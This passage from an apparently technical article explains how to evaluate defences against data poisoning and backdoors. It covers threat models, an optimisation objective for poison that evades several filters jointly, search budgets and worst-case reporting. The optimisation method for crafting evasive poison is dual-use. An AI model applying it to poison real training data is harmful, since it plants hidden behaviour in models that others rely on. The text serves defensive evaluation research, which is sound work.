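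An attacker who has a lot of information can still fail, as the tests of the shortcut defence showed. An evaluator can measure how much the information matters by running the attack at several levels of knowledge. For example, an attack might succeed 90% of the time when the attacker has the victim's exact data and 5% of the time with similar data from another source. The defence would then protect well against outsiders but hardly at all against an employee who could copy the dataset.

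### Designing the attack

Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include an adaptive attacker, but they don't explain how to design one. The re-tests that found weaknesses suggest a procedure.

The evaluator should first write down the threat model, with numbers. This should cover how many examples the attacker can add or alter, whether they can change labels, which data they have seen, how visible the trigger may be when they use it, and which random choices the defender keeps secret. The designers should then freeze the defence's code and settings, and any later patch needs a new test.

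Next, the evaluator lists the parts of the defence and the assumption behind each. In CGD, one score depends on CLIP rating a wrong label as implausible, and the other depends on the model learning triggers quickly. For each assumption, the evaluator designs poison that should violate it, trains a model with the full defence and checks whether the poison violated it. The shortcut experiments show why this check is necessary. If the shortcut still absorbs the poison, the attack needs more work, and the result does not show how the defence behaves when its assumption is false.

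Breaking the parts separately isn't enough. Suppose a defence has two filters. One removes 98% of poison A and none of poison B, and the other removes 98% of B and none of A. Either attack on its own loses 98% of its poison, and a paper could report that the filters complement each other. But there may be a poison C that gets past both. Let $F_1$ be the set of examples that the first filter accepts, and $F_2$ the set that the second accepts. The attacker needs effective poison in

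$$F_1\cap F_2,$$

and testing A and B says nothing about whether it exists. Evading both filters might weaken the poison so much that it becomes useless, but the evaluator has to search for it to find out. One way is to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{goal}}(P)+\sum_k \lambda_k\max\big(0,\;s_k(P)-t_k\big).$$

The first term is low when the poison $P$ achieves the attacker's aim. The score $s_k(P)$ is how suspicious the poison looks to part $k$ of the defence, and $t_k$ is the threshold above which that part rejects it. Poison that passes every part incurs no penalty. The weights $\lambda_k$ need tuning because too high a weight produces harmless poison and too low a weight produces poison that the defence removes. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, the evaluator can search for poison using a smooth approximation and then test it on the real defence, as Mujkanovic and colleagues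 did with SVD-GCN.

The evaluator then increases the number of search steps, restarts and stand-in models until the results level off, while keeping the poison rate and the other limits in the threat model fixed. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time after 10 steps, 9% after 100 and 31% after 1,000, its success is still rising, and a paper that stopped at 10 steps would have overstated protection by reporting 98%. If the figures were 2%, 3% and 3%, more of the same search would probably achieve little. A different kind of attack might still do better, so the evaluator should try several.

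### Scoring and reporting the results

For targeted attacks, the evaluator should record the result of the best attack on each target. Suppose there are ten targets and three attacks. Attack A succeeds on targets 1 to 3, attack B on targets 4 to 6, and attack C on targets 7 to 9. Nothing works on target 10. The average success rate is 30%, so an evaluator who reports the average could claim 70% protection. But an attacker who can use a different attack for each target succeeds on nine of the ten, so the worst-case success rate is 90% and the measured robustness is 10%.

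This calculation can exaggerate the danger if success depends on luck. Suppose instead that each attack has a 30% chance of working on any target, depending on the random seed that the victim uses for training. The chance that at least one of three attacks works in a given set of runs is

$$1-0.7^3\approx 66\%.$$

Picking the best attack for each target afterwards would then suggest a success rate of about 66%, but an attacker who has to choose in advance would succeed only 30% of the time. To avoid this overestimate, the evaluator can choose the best attack for each target in one set of training runs and measure its success in a new set with different seeds.

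The number of runs matters too. An attack that fails on all ten targets could still have a substantial true success rate, since one that works 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row in about 5% of experiments. A hundred failures in a row would rule out any rate above about 3% with the same confidence. Backdoor papers often test a trigger on thousands of pictures, which gives a precise success rate for one trained model but doesn't show how much the rate would change if the defender retrained the model. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the whole experiment and reporting how much the results vary.

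Evaluators should report each attack success rate alongside the rate for the undefended model and the clean accuracy of both models. They should also run the defence on data with no poison, since most defenders will have clean data most of the time and the defence may still reduce their model's accuracy.

Finally, people who didn't design the defence should try to break it. They have no stake in its success, and they may notice an assumption that its designers took for granted. In Nasr and colleagues' competition on language models, the human attackers collectively beat the automated search. A similar competition for poisoning would need a lot of computing time, because every serious attempt requires at least one training run. Entrants could submit poisoned datasets, and the organisers could run the defence on them.

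Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results, so that researchers don't have to repeat the same experiments. That would save a lot of computation, but if the list contained only fixed attacks, designers could tune their defences to beat only those. The list would be more useful if anyone could add an attack on a listed defence, and if it showed each defence's worst result so far, along with how many people had tried to break it and how much computing time they had used.
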